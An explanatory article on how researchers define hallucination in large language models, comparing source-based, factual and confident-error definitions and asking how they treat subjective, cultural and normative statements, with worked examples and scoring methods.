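# Definitions of hallucination in large language models, and whether they cover subjective, cultural and normative errors

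## What the word hallucination is used for

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output that reads well but fails a check, usually against a document the user supplied, the facts of the world or the available evidence. People use the word mostly for the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An invented birthday or a made-up citation is a hallucination under nearly every definition. Researchers disagree about why, and the disagreement starts to matter when the output contains statements that nobody can simply look up, such as that a film is moving or that a lie was justified.

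A language model writes an answer by repeatedly picking a likely next word or word fragment and adding it to the text. It learns the probabilities of possible continuations during pretraining, when developers fit it to an enormous collection of existing writing. A second stage of training shifts those probabilities toward answers that people find helpful. The model looks nothing up unless it is connected to a search engine or a database. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, explains that a fluent and confident output can still be wrong because the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

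Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A wrong date is as fluent as the right one, and a model can't infer his birthday from other people's. The paper derives a lower bound for such errors. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that this pressure towards error does not apply to recurring regularities such as grammar. Later training could in principle teach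 a model to answer "I don't know". But most of the tests that developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, so a model can score higher by guessing than by leaving a blank.

### From psychiatry to chatbots

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perceptual experience without an external stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) starts from this clinical sense. Computer scientists first used the word for something desirable. Eric Mjolsness used it in a doctoral thesis in 1986, and by around 2000 it was an established term in computer vision, where a program "hallucinated" extra pixels to make a blurred image more useful. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces the word from there to its present negative sense. Researchers in image captioning and object detection began to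 use it for objects that a system reported but that were not in the picture.

Language researchers adopted the word's negative sense. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles described machine translations that were "quite fluent but entirely unrelated to the input", and a year later Lee and colleagues described translations with no connection to the source. Such errors are easy to define and fairly easy to spot in translations and summaries, because both can be compared with the original text. Maynez and colleagues (2020) used "hallucination" for content in summaries that was unfaithful to the input document. Ji and colleagues then generalised the usage in their *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), which covered translation, summarisation, dialogue and several other tasks, and defined a hallucination as generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the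 source provided.

Chatbots led people to use "hallucination" without reference to a source document. Someone who asks a chatbot for a date or a diagnosis usually supplies no document for the answer to be faithful to. Shuster and colleagues (2021) used the word for plausible-looking statements that are factually incorrect. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations, meaning "confident statements that are not true". After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the word spread to medicine, law and education, where Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions from before that date. Dictionary.com made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023. In roughly five years, people had gone from checking outputs against a source document to checking them against facts about the world, and they still called the errors hallucinations.

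Psychiatrists and philosophers have objected to using the word "hallucination" for language model errors. Østergaard and colleagues argued in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that a language model has no sensory perception and that its errors come from data and prompts, so they are not analogous to perceiving something without a stimulus. They added that the metaphor stigmatises people with schizophrenia. Hicks and colleagues (2024) object instead that models are indifferent to truth, which a word for misperception misdescribes. Critics have proposed confabulation, delusion, fabrication and "stochastic parroting" (repeating patterns from training data without understanding) as replacements, but Maleki and colleagues observe that confabulation and delusion also have psychiatric associations. A new name would also leave open the harder question of which standard makes an output false or unsupported.

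### How far usage diverges

To find out how many meanings of "hallucination" were in use, Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases, including PubMed, IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar, for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. Of the 3,753 records they found, they kept the 333 that define the term for language models, either with their own definition or with one from a paper they cite. Of these, 88 came from academic work in general, 82 from health and four from machine translation. Usage was inconsistent even within a single application. In translation, hallucination is variously defined as output that is fluent but irrelevant, fluent but inadequate, or abnormal and unrelated to the source.

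Other definitions in the review use different standards. Wang and colleagues (2023) define hallucination as output unfaithful to the training data. Narayanan and colleagues (2023) define it as confident responses that appear faithful but are nonsensical when compared with common knowledge. The review's weaknesses are that it covers only English, narrowed the largest searches to keep the reading manageable, and used ChatGPT 3.5 to reduce each field's definitions to key points. However, it prints all 333 definitions, so readers can see how they vary without relying on the summaries.

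Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024) audited 103 publications on natural language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners for *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*. Müller and colleagues report that this study, too, found that the definition drifts, and that it found a gap between how researchers define the term and how the people affected experience the phenomenon. This gap matters for errors of taste and custom, which an affected reader may feel sharply but a researcher's definition may not cover. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for the findings that the share of papers explicitly defining the word has fallen steadily since 2021 and that about 40 percent of the researchers asked would prefer "fabrication".

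In a narrower audit of their own, Kim and colleagues took all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading machine learning and language processing conferences (ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR, ACL and EMNLP) between 2021 and 2025, and sorted them by definition. Thirty-six papers (40 percent) defined hallucination as any factual error, whether or not it was expressed confidently, and 32 (35 percent) as a confident error. Another 19 (21 percent) defined it as output unfaithful to a given document or context, and the remaining four as output that contradicts itself. Three quarters of the papers thus tie the word to factual error, and none of the four categories mentions taste, custom or obligation. This is the best count so far of what specialists mean when they use the word in a title, though it leaves out work that studies the same failures under another title, and putting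 each paper in a single category hides mixed definitions.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. Under this distinction, a model that answers "I am not sure" falls in a different class from one that asserts a falsehood. When asked which dimensions matter most for sorting hallucinations, 19 chose whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies it, and 18 chose whether the error comes from training or from the moment of generation. Few chose the type of task. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that researchers in the field are more interested in the causes of errors than in the settings where they occur.

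Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues, in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people looked for hallucinations in generated text, and found that definitions, terminology and procedure varied substantially. Such human evaluations are the gold standard for automatic detectors, so a detector that agrees with the raters in one study may not detect what the raters in another counted as hallucination.

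The word is used more broadly outside language research. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* reports that some published definitions in medical imaging contradict each other. A 2026 scoping review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, counts unsupported diagnostic and therapeutic recommendations as hallucinations. A therapeutic recommendation concerns what someone should do, so this usage covers more than statements of fact. *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* adopts a definition that covers content that is grammatically correct and "deviates from user expectations". That definition could include a true answer that disappoints a customer, which seems too broad.

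### What a definition has to fix

The definitions vary, but they share a structure. Müller and colleagues note that the usual categories of hallucination all depend on a relationship between the output and a reference, meaning whatever the output is checked against. A definition therefore has to specify a reference and which relation to it counts as failure. Many definitions add a condition on manner, such as fluency or confidence. The table breaks six of the definitions above into these parts.

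| Definition | Reference | What counts as failure | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koehn and Knowles (translation) | the input text | being unrelated to it | fluent |
| Maynez and colleagues (summarisation) | the input document | being unfaithful to it | none stated |
| Shuster and colleagues (language models) | the facts | being incorrect | plausible-looking |
| Wang and colleagues (ChatGPT) | the training data | being unfaithful to it | none stated |
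| Narayanan and colleagues (language generation) | common knowledge | being nonsensical by its light | confident, apparently faithful |
| *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* | context, user expectations, the current task | violating, deviating from or being irrelevant to them | grammatically correct |

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on what it is checked against. Suppose that a website in the training text gives Kalai's birthday wrongly and a model repeats the mistake. The answer is false, but the training data supports it. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and mention inconsistency with the training data as a common alternative definition. They can treat the two together only because they assume in their proof that the training data has no errors, which is not true of real training data.

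Their mathematical theory of hallucination also leaves open what counts as an error. It splits the set of plausible strings $\mathcal{X}$ into errors $\mathcal{E}$ and valid strings $\mathcal{V}$, and the results hold for any such split. They apply it to hallucination by defining $\mathcal{E}$ as the strings that contain at least one plausible falsehood. The actual date determines whether a stated birthday is an error, but someone has to decide what counts as an error in a remark about good manners before the theory can be applied.

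A definition should specify the relation between the output and the reference as carefully as the reference itself, because the source may not cover everything in the output. If a summary adds a true detail that the document never mentions, the detail is a hallucination under a definition that counts anything the document doesn't support, but not under one that counts only what the document contradicts. Ji and colleagues call output that contradicts the source intrinsic hallucination, and output that the source neither supports nor contradicts extrinsic hallucination.

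Kim and colleagues describe a scale of manner, from output that merely sounds fluent to output asserted with unwarranted certainty. Current models are fluent by default, so requiring fluency would exclude almost nothing, and they therefore propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors. Müller and colleagues think the text alone is not enough to judge by, because a hedged falsehood that a reader notices and discounts then gets the same label as a confident one that the reader acts on. In their supervised study, 193 people talked with chatbots and rated them from −1 to +1. Factual accuracy scored 0.34, traceability of sources 0.18 and honesty of presentation 0.09. Nobody checked the answers, so these scores measure impressions, but participants were less satisfied with how the chatbots presented information than with how accurate it seemed.

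### Three kinds of error and a running example

Most published definitions of hallucination suit errors in dates, names and citations, where the reference is easy to find. They are harder to apply to subjective, cultural and normative errors.

A subjective error is a fault in a statement of taste, opinion or interpretation, where no agreed fact settles the matter. For example, a study guide might describe the ending of *King Lear* as cheerful.

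A text makes a cultural error when it presents a community's practices, symbols or expectations in a way that members of that community consider wrong. For example, a travel guide to Japan might advise diners to stand their chopsticks upright in their rice, a gesture that Japanese readers associate with offerings to the dead.

A normative error is a fault in a statement about what is required, permitted, right or wrong. Air Canada's chatbot produced one when it told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the airline issued his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after the flight, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay the customer damages.

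These kinds overlap with each other and with ordinary factual error. The chopstick advice both describes a custom and tells the diner what to do. The airline's policy was a rule, but its content was also a fact that anyone could check on a web page.

The definitions can be compared using one invented example. A language model receives a data sheet for a restaurant in Seoul with two entries: the food is Italian, and the prices are low. The model uses it to write a six-sentence description.

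- (a) The restaurant serves Italian food.
- (b) It opened in 1987.
- (c) The atmosphere is amazing.
- (d) Diners are expected to tip.
- (e) It is wrong to order the veal.
- (f) Everyone agrees that it is the best restaurant in town.

In the example, the restaurant actually opened in 1994. Tipping is not customary in Korea. The data sheet does not mention the opening year, the atmosphere, tipping, the veal or the restaurant's reputation, so only (a) has any support in the model's input. A business register would settle (b), and anyone who eats out in Seoul could say whether (d) is true. It is much less clear what one would consult to check (c) and (e). Sentence (f) contains a judgement of taste but is phrased as a report of what other people think, which a survey could test.

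## Hallucination as unfaithfulness to a source

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji and colleagues check generated text against its source, and they illustrate intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination with a news text about vaccines. According to the text, the American drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, so a summary that puts the approval in 2021 contradicts it and is an intrinsic hallucination. The text also mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun. A summary that adds that China has started trials is an extrinsic hallucination, because the text neither confirms this nor rules it out.

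The source depends on the task. In summarisation it is the article, in data-to-text generation a table or list of facts, and in dialogue the conversation so far plus any background text the system received. Ji and colleagues distinguish faithfulness to this source from factuality, which is agreement with the world. They accept that true additions can make a text more informative, but report that most researchers treat them with caution because readers can't verify them from the source. They also class a real person's phone number as a hallucination when a model reproduces it from its training text, because the number is not in the source.

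Two of the survey's examples of extrinsic hallucination involve feelings. In one, a Chinese sentence says that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday, and the translation adds that he went "happily" and with a friend. In the other, a system replies in a chat about tennis that it likes Djokovic. The survey has no separate class for moods or preferences, so the added happiness and the added friend get the same label, although a witness could be confident only about whether the friend was there.

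### Sorting errors by what follows from what

The two types group some quite different errors together. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, showed this with a small input about a restaurant, also found in the Seoul data sheet, in which the food is Italian and the price is low. His analysis uses logical consequence. A statement $A$ entails a statement $B$, written $A \models B$, if $B$ is true in every situation in which $A$ is true. The output adds nothing if the input entails it, and leaves nothing out if it entails the input. When neither entails the other, he also checks whether the input entails that the output is false.

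The table lists the five possible results, with the labels for the same outputs from three earlier schemes. Dušek and Kasner (2020) used only the labels hallucination and omission. Thomson and Reiter (2020) sorted errors by what is wrong in the text, such as a number, a name or another word.

| Output | Relation to the input | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
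| "an affordable Italian restaurant" | each entails the other | no error | no error | no error |
| "an Italian restaurant" | too weak: only the input entails the output | omission | not covered | not covered |
| "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | too strong: only the output entails the input | hallucination | extrinsic | word error |
| "a veggie restaurant" | independent: neither entails the other | hallucination and omission | extrinsic | word error |
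| "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | contradictory | hallucination and omission | intrinsic | not covered |

Dušek and Kasner's scheme gives the same label to a description that calls a restaurant vegetarian when it may well be and one that calls an Italian restaurant Norwegian. Ji and colleagues separate those two errors but group together two descriptions that add "vegetarian", one of which keeps everything in the input while the other omits the cuisine and price. Thomson and Reiter's scheme also merges these cases, though van Deemter concedes that someone could apply it differently and call "Norwegian" a wrong name. He objects to grouping these errors together because they pose different risks to people who rely on the text.

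The same analysis works for numbers. If the input gives the temperature as above 22 degrees, "above 21" is too weak, "above 23" is too strong, "below 25" is independent and "below 22" is contradictory. Van Deemter also covers outputs that are empty ("Italian or not") or contradict themselves ("a veggie steak restaurant"). He deliberately doesn't consider whether the output is true, since he is asking only whether it matches the input.

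Some of the difficulties he lists involve taste and custom. Whether a temperature above 22 degrees entails that it is a warm day depends on the season and on who is asking. A weather report of "wall-to-wall sunshine" mentions walls that are not in the input, so only a reader who knows the idiom will accept it as faithful. Even the Norwegian case can't be settled by logic alone, because "Norwegian" contradicts "Italian" only if a restaurant can't be both. Anyone applying the analysis has to decide how much background knowledge to use, and people from different countries may use different knowledge.

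### What happens to an added opinion

A restaurant data sheet that covers only food and price entails neither "This place has an amazing atmosphere" nor its negation. The sentence is therefore independent of the input, which makes it an extrinsic hallucination in Ji and colleagues' terms. It would be classified the same way even if the atmosphere were dismal. Under this definition, an opinion that the source doesn't contain can be classified as ungrounded, but not as mistaken.

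The case is different when the source itself expresses an opinion. If a reviewer called the atmosphere dreary and the summary calls it amazing, the summary contradicts its source by misreporting the reviewer's opinion, whether or not that opinion was right.

Van Deemter and his colleagues encountered praise like that in the atmosphere sentence during a pilot study in which domain experts applied his analysis to commercial advertisements. Some of the generated texts contained unprompted praise of this kind, which was unsupported by his own analysis. The team nevertheless encouraged the annotators to overlook it, because its falsity would be difficult to prove in court if a customer complained. Van Deemter admits that this goes beyond his analysis, because it depends on whether the output is true in the world rather than whether it follows from the input.

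The reason makes sense for advertising, where customer complaints are a large part of the damage from a false advertisement. It would be a poor general rule, though, because it would exempt invented facts as well as praise. If a description added that the owner's grandmother invented the tomato sauce, a customer could hardly disprove it, but most annotators would surely want to mark it. The outcome also depends on whether the description is accused of being false or of adding to its source. Nobody can prove that an atmosphere is not amazing, but anyone with the data sheet can show that it doesn't mention atmosphere.

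*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studies hotel highlights, short promotional lines that a language model writes from a hotel's description and reviews. Phrases such as "a local gem" do not count as errors, even when the description doesn't support them. Yet the instructions to annotators define "non-checkable" errors as anything missing from the description, whether objective, like a swimming pool, or subjective, like quietness. "Quiet" and "a gem" are both unsupported judgements, but they are probably treated differently because a guest kept awake by traffic has something definite to complain about.

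Schmidtová and colleagues then rated 60 of the marked passages by whether clients would complain. They found no actual error in 32. Of the rest, 13 were unlikely to cause complaints, 13 might cause complaints without a demand for compensation, and two might lead to compensation claims or serious damage to the company's reputation. Contradictions of the description most often had the higher impact, followed by non-checkable statements. This supports van Deemter's idea of weighing errors by their consequences, but the researchers did not rate subjective and objective additions separately, so these figures don't show whether unsupported praise is as harmless as he assumed.

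### Opinions in conversation

Two years before van Deemter's article, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had taken the opposite line on opinions. They studied knowledge-grounded dialogue, in which one speaker receives a short passage and uses it to tell the other about a topic. Annotators compared each reply with its passage and chose one of five labels:

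- entailment, if the passage fully supports the reply;
- hallucination, if the passage does not allow the reader to verify the reply, even if it is true;
- partial hallucination, if the reply mixes the two;
- generic, for replies such as "Sounds good";
- uncooperative, if the passage supports the reply but the reply misleads or doesn't fit the conversation.

The scheme explicitly counts personal opinions, experiences and feelings as hallucinations unless they come from the passage. Annotators also labeled the purpose of each reply. "Disclosure" means revealing the speaker's opinions or feelings, "edification" means giving objective information, and "advisement" means giving suggestions, commands or prohibitions.

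The first part of the study audited replies written by people in three collections of conversations that developers used for training. Two linguists judged 200 replies from the best known collection, Wizard of Wikipedia, and labelled 62 percent as wholly or partly hallucinated. Crowd workers who judged 4,000 replies put the share at 74.4 percent. Disclosure accounted for 50.9 percent of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia and for 56.2 and 61.5 percent in the other two collections. Under this scheme, a person's statement that she loved bowling counted as a hallucination even if it was true.

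The judges agreed well. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89 for the linguists and 0.75 for the crowd workers. The judges could tell that an opinion was missing from a passage of about 27 words without sharing it or even finding it reasonable. This is an advantage of checking opinions against a source rather than judging their merits.

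Dziri and colleagues also trained three models, all now long obsolete, on these conversations. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 81.2 percent of GPT-2's replies were wholly or partly hallucinated. The figure fell to 36 percent for CTRL, which its developers had steered away from subjective language, but 42 percent of CTRL's replies were uncooperative. Most of those copied large chunks of the passage with little regard for what the other speaker had said. A developer who counts every opinion as an error may end up with a system that mostly repeats its source.

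Under the annotation guidelines in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), the same opinion could count as a hallucination by itself and as harmless chat next to some grounded information. In one example, a reply remarks that bowling is "pretty hard" and then says that four strikes in a row are called a turkey, when the correct number is three. Annotators were to mark "four" and ignore the remark, but if the remark was the entire reply, they were to mark all of it. Ji and colleagues explain that researchers are more tolerant of unsupported content in dialogue than in summarisation because users also want a chatbot to be engaging.

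### Added characterisations and lost attributions

Reporters have less use for an engaging tone, and part of their job is to report who holds an opinion. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested AI tools on the kind of document search a newsroom might do. They collected 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the documents a user uploads. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony with page numbers. The researchers gave the tools 10, 100 or 300 documents at a time, though ChatGPT accepted no more than 100.

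One author checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of them (30 percent). The rate was 40 percent each for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13 percent for NotebookLM. These rates are rough because the study used one topic, one annotator and few responses, and Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional.

The tools rarely invented names or numbers. Instead, they added characterisations that the documents did not support, such as saying an article was "written for a general audience". They also turned attributed opinions into general statements, for example by presenting a senator's view at a hearing as a fact about the dangers of TikTok. Hedges such as "is seen as" did not help, because the reader still could not tell who saw it that way. The researchers used a published taxonomy with categories for things like wrong numbers and dates, and they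 put almost all of these errors under "miscellaneous".

Van Deemter's analysis works well for the senator's case. A senator's belief that TikTok is dangerous does not entail that TikTok is dangerous, so the general statement is ungrounded. An annotator can establish this without having an opinion on TikTok.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, found the same faults in a much larger study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found significant problems with separating opinion from fact in 6 percent of the answers. For example, Copilot stated as fact a Czech politician's claim, made in an interview, that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history.

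The journalists also looked for editorialising, meaning words that imply a value judgement absent from the cited source. Among the 2,221 answers that drew on the broadcasters' own content, 141 (6 percent) had a significant problem of this kind. ChatGPT called President Trump's way of calculating tariffs "simplistic" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF. RTBF's objection that it had not used the word holds even if the method was simplistic. Individual broadcasters reported rates between 2 and 15 percent, but the EBU warns that they may not all have applied the scale the same way.

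Attributions also disappear when an assistant condenses a conversation into notes for later use. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) uses the term "factwashing" for rewrites that keep a claim but drop who said it, how sure they were or when it held. This happened in 55 percent of notes made from conversational hearsay and 7 percent of notes from business email. In a follow-up, *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) put the source and degree of certainty in labelled fields instead of a bracketed aside. The share of notes that still marked the claim as uncertain after heavy compression rose from 14.4 to 30.3 percent with one Claude model and from 40.8 to 56.1 percent with another.

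### True statements that mislead

A text can give readers a false belief even when every sentence in it follows from the source. One basketball report read: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. The EBU's journalists found a similar case when ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024. The source had recorded 219 events, examined 29 of them in detail and found an effect in 25. Changing "analyzed" to "recorded" would make the sentence true, but readers would still think the share was about 11 percent, when 86 percent of the events examined showed an effect.

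Van Deemter would catch some of these cases by interpreting each sentence in its context before asking what follows from the input. Read that way, the second basketball sentence places Thomas on the Grizzlies, which the match data contradict. For others he borrows from a logic of lying by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010). A speaker tells a half-truth by communicating a true statement $p$ from which the hearer will infer a false statement $r$:

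$$C_{SH}\,p \;\wedge\; \neg C_{SH}\,r \;\wedge\; B_H(p \to r), \quad \text{where } p \text{ is true and } r \text{ is false.}$$

$C_{SH}$ means that the speaker communicates something to the hearer, and $B_H$ means that the hearer believes it. One example is a man who boasts of his permanent job at a company but doesn't mention that the company is nearly bankrupt. Omission alone can have the same effect, as when a forecast leaves out a hurricane and listeners conclude that none is coming. Van Deemter expects annotators to disagree considerably if they try to apply these categories to essays.

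In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025), Reiter proposed a simpler rule, under which a statement is a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something untrue, even if the statement is literally true. The basketball report is one of his examples. He had held a version of this view since at least April 2020, when he argued that accuracy errors include misleading wording and wrong inferences from context.

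The rule fits the harm better than a sentence-by-sentence comparison does, since people act on what they come to believe. But it makes the facts the standard instead of the source, and its result depends on the reader, since a fan who knows which team Thomas played for is not misled. Applying the rule therefore requires choosing a reader, presumably an ordinary member of the intended audience, and a careless reader's mistakes shouldn't count against the writer.

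Reiter lists subjective statements among his borderline cases, such as a text calling an attraction 10 km away "close", but does not say how his rule would treat them. Reiter's rule seems to give a usable answer if we ask what else an opinion leads readers to believe. Someone who reads that a restaurant has an amazing atmosphere may well assume that somebody has been there and enjoyed it. That belief is false if the model had only a data sheet about food and prices, but would be true if the model had summarised twenty enthusiastic reviews. So an opinion can mislead readers about the evidence behind it, even if there is no fact about whether the atmosphere is amazing. Readers who take the sentence as advertising, or who know that a program wrote it from a data sheet, will not form that belief, so in their case Reiter's rule gives no reason to object.

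### The restaurant description

Applied to the description of the restaurant in Seoul, the rules give the following results.

| Sentence | Unsupported by the source? | Could a customer prove it false? | Does it lead readers to a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Italian food | no | no | no |
| (b) opened in 1987 | yes | yes | yes |
| (c) amazing atmosphere | yes | hardly | if they assume that someone has been there |
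| (d) diners should tip | yes | yes | yes |
| (e) wrong to order the veal | yes | hardly | if they assume that someone had a reason |
| (f) everyone agrees it is the best | yes | yes, with one dissenting diner | if its reputation is worse than that |

The source-based definition classifies five of the six sentences as extrinsic hallucinations, without distinguishing among a wrong date, a compliment, a false report of local custom and a prohibition. Sentence (b) would still be an extrinsic hallucination if it gave the correct year, 1994.

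Sentence (d) can change from unsupported to contradictory if the person judging it may use background knowledge. Someone who knows that Koreans do not customarily tip will combine this with the restaurant's location and find a contradiction, much as van Deemter finds one between "Norwegian" and "Italian", but a judge unaware of the custom will still call the sentence unsupported. If the owner had written in the data sheet that diners should tip, (d) would be faithful even though it conflicts with Korean custom.

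Besides its verdict, sentence (e) presupposes that the restaurant serves veal, which a menu could confirm or refute. The claim that ordering the veal is wrong is as ungrounded as the praise in (c), and the courtroom test would exempt both, even though (e) tells readers what they ought not to do. Sentence (f) attributes an opinion to people whom nobody asked, which is the reverse of the error the newsroom researchers found, where an opinion was no longer attributed to the person who held it.

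The description also omits the low prices, one of only two facts on the data sheet, which checking each sentence separately would not reveal. Van Deemter's analysis of the whole text would reveal the omission, but it would class all six sentences together as independent of the input, without showing that (a) is fine. Checking a longer text this way therefore takes two passes, one over the individual claims for additions and one over the whole text for omissions.

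All of this requires a data sheet. If someone just asks a chatbot about the restaurant, there is no obvious input to compare the answer with. Van Deemter considers treating everything that shaped the answer, including the training data, as the input, but that much text will contradict itself, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement. All six sentences would then count as faithful, including the one about the veal. For open-ended questions he therefore asks whether the output is true, though he doubts that anyone can always judge this objectively, for example in a political essay.

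## Hallucination as factual error, and as confident error

Most of the papers that Kim and colleagues audited define hallucination as factual error, which people can check for without a data sheet. Checking against the facts also distinguishes a wrong opening year from a right one, which checking against a source does not. It is less clear how this definition applies to subjective statements such as compliments.

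*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines factual hallucination formally. $D$ is the set of all objectively true statements about the world, and an answer to a factual question is a factual hallucination if at least one of its factual assertions is not in $D$. One of the survey's examples is the answer that Joe Biden assumed the presidency in 2020, when he won the election that year but took office in January 2021. The restriction to factual assertions matters because no opinion belongs to $D$. If opinions counted as assertions, every opinion would be a hallucination, including those that everybody shares.

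*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fact contradiction from fact fabrication. A model contradicts the facts when its claim conflicts with what people know, as when it lists TF-IDF, a formula for weighting words, among pretrained language models. It fabricates when it invents an entity, or when it makes claims about a real one that reliable sources can neither confirm nor disprove. Creative fiction is exempt. Read literally, the rule about real entities also covers praise for a real restaurant's atmosphere, since no reliable source could confirm or disprove it. Xu and colleagues probably didn't intend this, as they illustrate the category with unverified claims and quotes.

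### From an answer to a score

A long answer usually contains both true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not very informative. Researchers therefore split the answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be judged true or false separately, and report the share that are true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests built largely at Meta, does this in a task called LongWiki. It asks a model for at least a paragraph on a subject from Wikipedia, such as the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion, and scores the answer as follows.

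1. A second language model splits each sentence into claims.
2. In the same pass, it leaves out anything that nobody could verify.
3. A program finds Wikipedia pages whose titles contain names from the question, cuts them into short passages and picks the five passages closest to each claim.
4. A language model decides whether those passages support the claim.

If $N$ claims remain after the second step and the passages support $S$ of them, the answer's precision is $S/N$. A model could get perfect precision by writing one safe sentence, so Bang and colleagues also divide $S$ by a fixed quota of 32 claims and combine the two figures. Among the 13 models they tested, all now old, average precision ranged from 38 percent for Mistral Nemo to 71 percent for GPT-4o.

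Splitting a sentence into claims without losing information is hard. Bang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress, which has a chrysanthemum design similar to another flag's but smaller, on a white background and in a square shape. They split it into three claims, about the chrysanthemum, the white background and the square shape. This omits the relative size of the design, which anyone could check against pictures of the two flags, so an error about the size would not change the score.

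The score also measures support in Wikipedia, so a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention counts against the model. The older definition similarly penalizes a true detail that is missing from the source.

### What happens to the opinions

The second step determines how this method treats matters of taste. *VERISCORE* (2024), the scoring method from which Bang and colleagues took their extraction prompt, introduced the step to correct two earlier methods, FActScore and SAFE, which implicitly treated every claim as verifiable and so extracted some that were not. VERISCORE keeps only claims that describe a single event or state, with details such as time and place that tie it to the real world. The extracting model leaves out advice, fictional stories and subjective opinions.

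*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a later evaluation of such methods, defines a fact as a statement that can be "objectively verified as true or false". It says good extraction should capture all the verifiable information in a text and avoid explicitly including the rest. By that standard, it is a fault to omit the size of the chrysanthemum or to keep a remark that the flag is beautiful.

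Human annotators work under similar instructions. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, built a dataset called HELM by having six language models continue Wikipedia articles. Two people then checked every sentence against Wikipedia and, if it had no relevant information, against the first 20 results of a Google search. The researchers kept only the sentences on which both agreed, and counted factual errors but not grammatical mistakes or subjective opinions. In their example, Ronald Reagan's presidency is a fact, while his attractiveness is a matter of opinion.

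Short-answer tests exclude opinions earlier, when their makers choose the questions. For another of their tasks, PreciseWikiQA, Bang and colleagues generate questions from Wikipedia and require each to be objective and fully answerable from the page. The answer should be a single word or phrase, and they discard any question whose answer is longer than ten words. Kim and colleagues choose questions from two existing collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and drop any that lack a short, unambiguous answer, including those whose answer is a date range.

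Filtering out opinions makes sense for a fact-checker. Nobody can look up whether Reagan was attractive, and an automatic judge asked to check the statement would probably call it unsupported. But the final figure then doesn't measure errors in the opinions.

Suppose a model writes about a film and its answer contains ten claims. Six are factual, such as who directed the film and how long it runs, and five of these are true. The other four are evaluative: the film is moving, the lead is miscast, the ending drags, and the jury was wrong to ignore it. There are at least three ways to score this answer.

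| Treatment of the four opinions | Score |
|---|---|
| left out | 5/6, or 83 percent |
| counted as unsupported | 5/10, or 50 percent |
| given half a point each | 7/10, or 70 percent |

The half point has a precedent. One of the detectors that Xu and colleagues used for comparison, ANAH-v2, can label a text "No Fact". When they needed a yes or no on whether a text was hallucinated, they counted that label as 0.5.

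None of the three figures measures the quality of the opinions. Every score in the table would be the same if the model had called the film tedious, the lead perfectly cast, the ending too short and the jury right. A scorer that leaves opinions out also lets a model add any number of them without penalty, while one that counts them as unsupported gives a model a higher score for omitting them.

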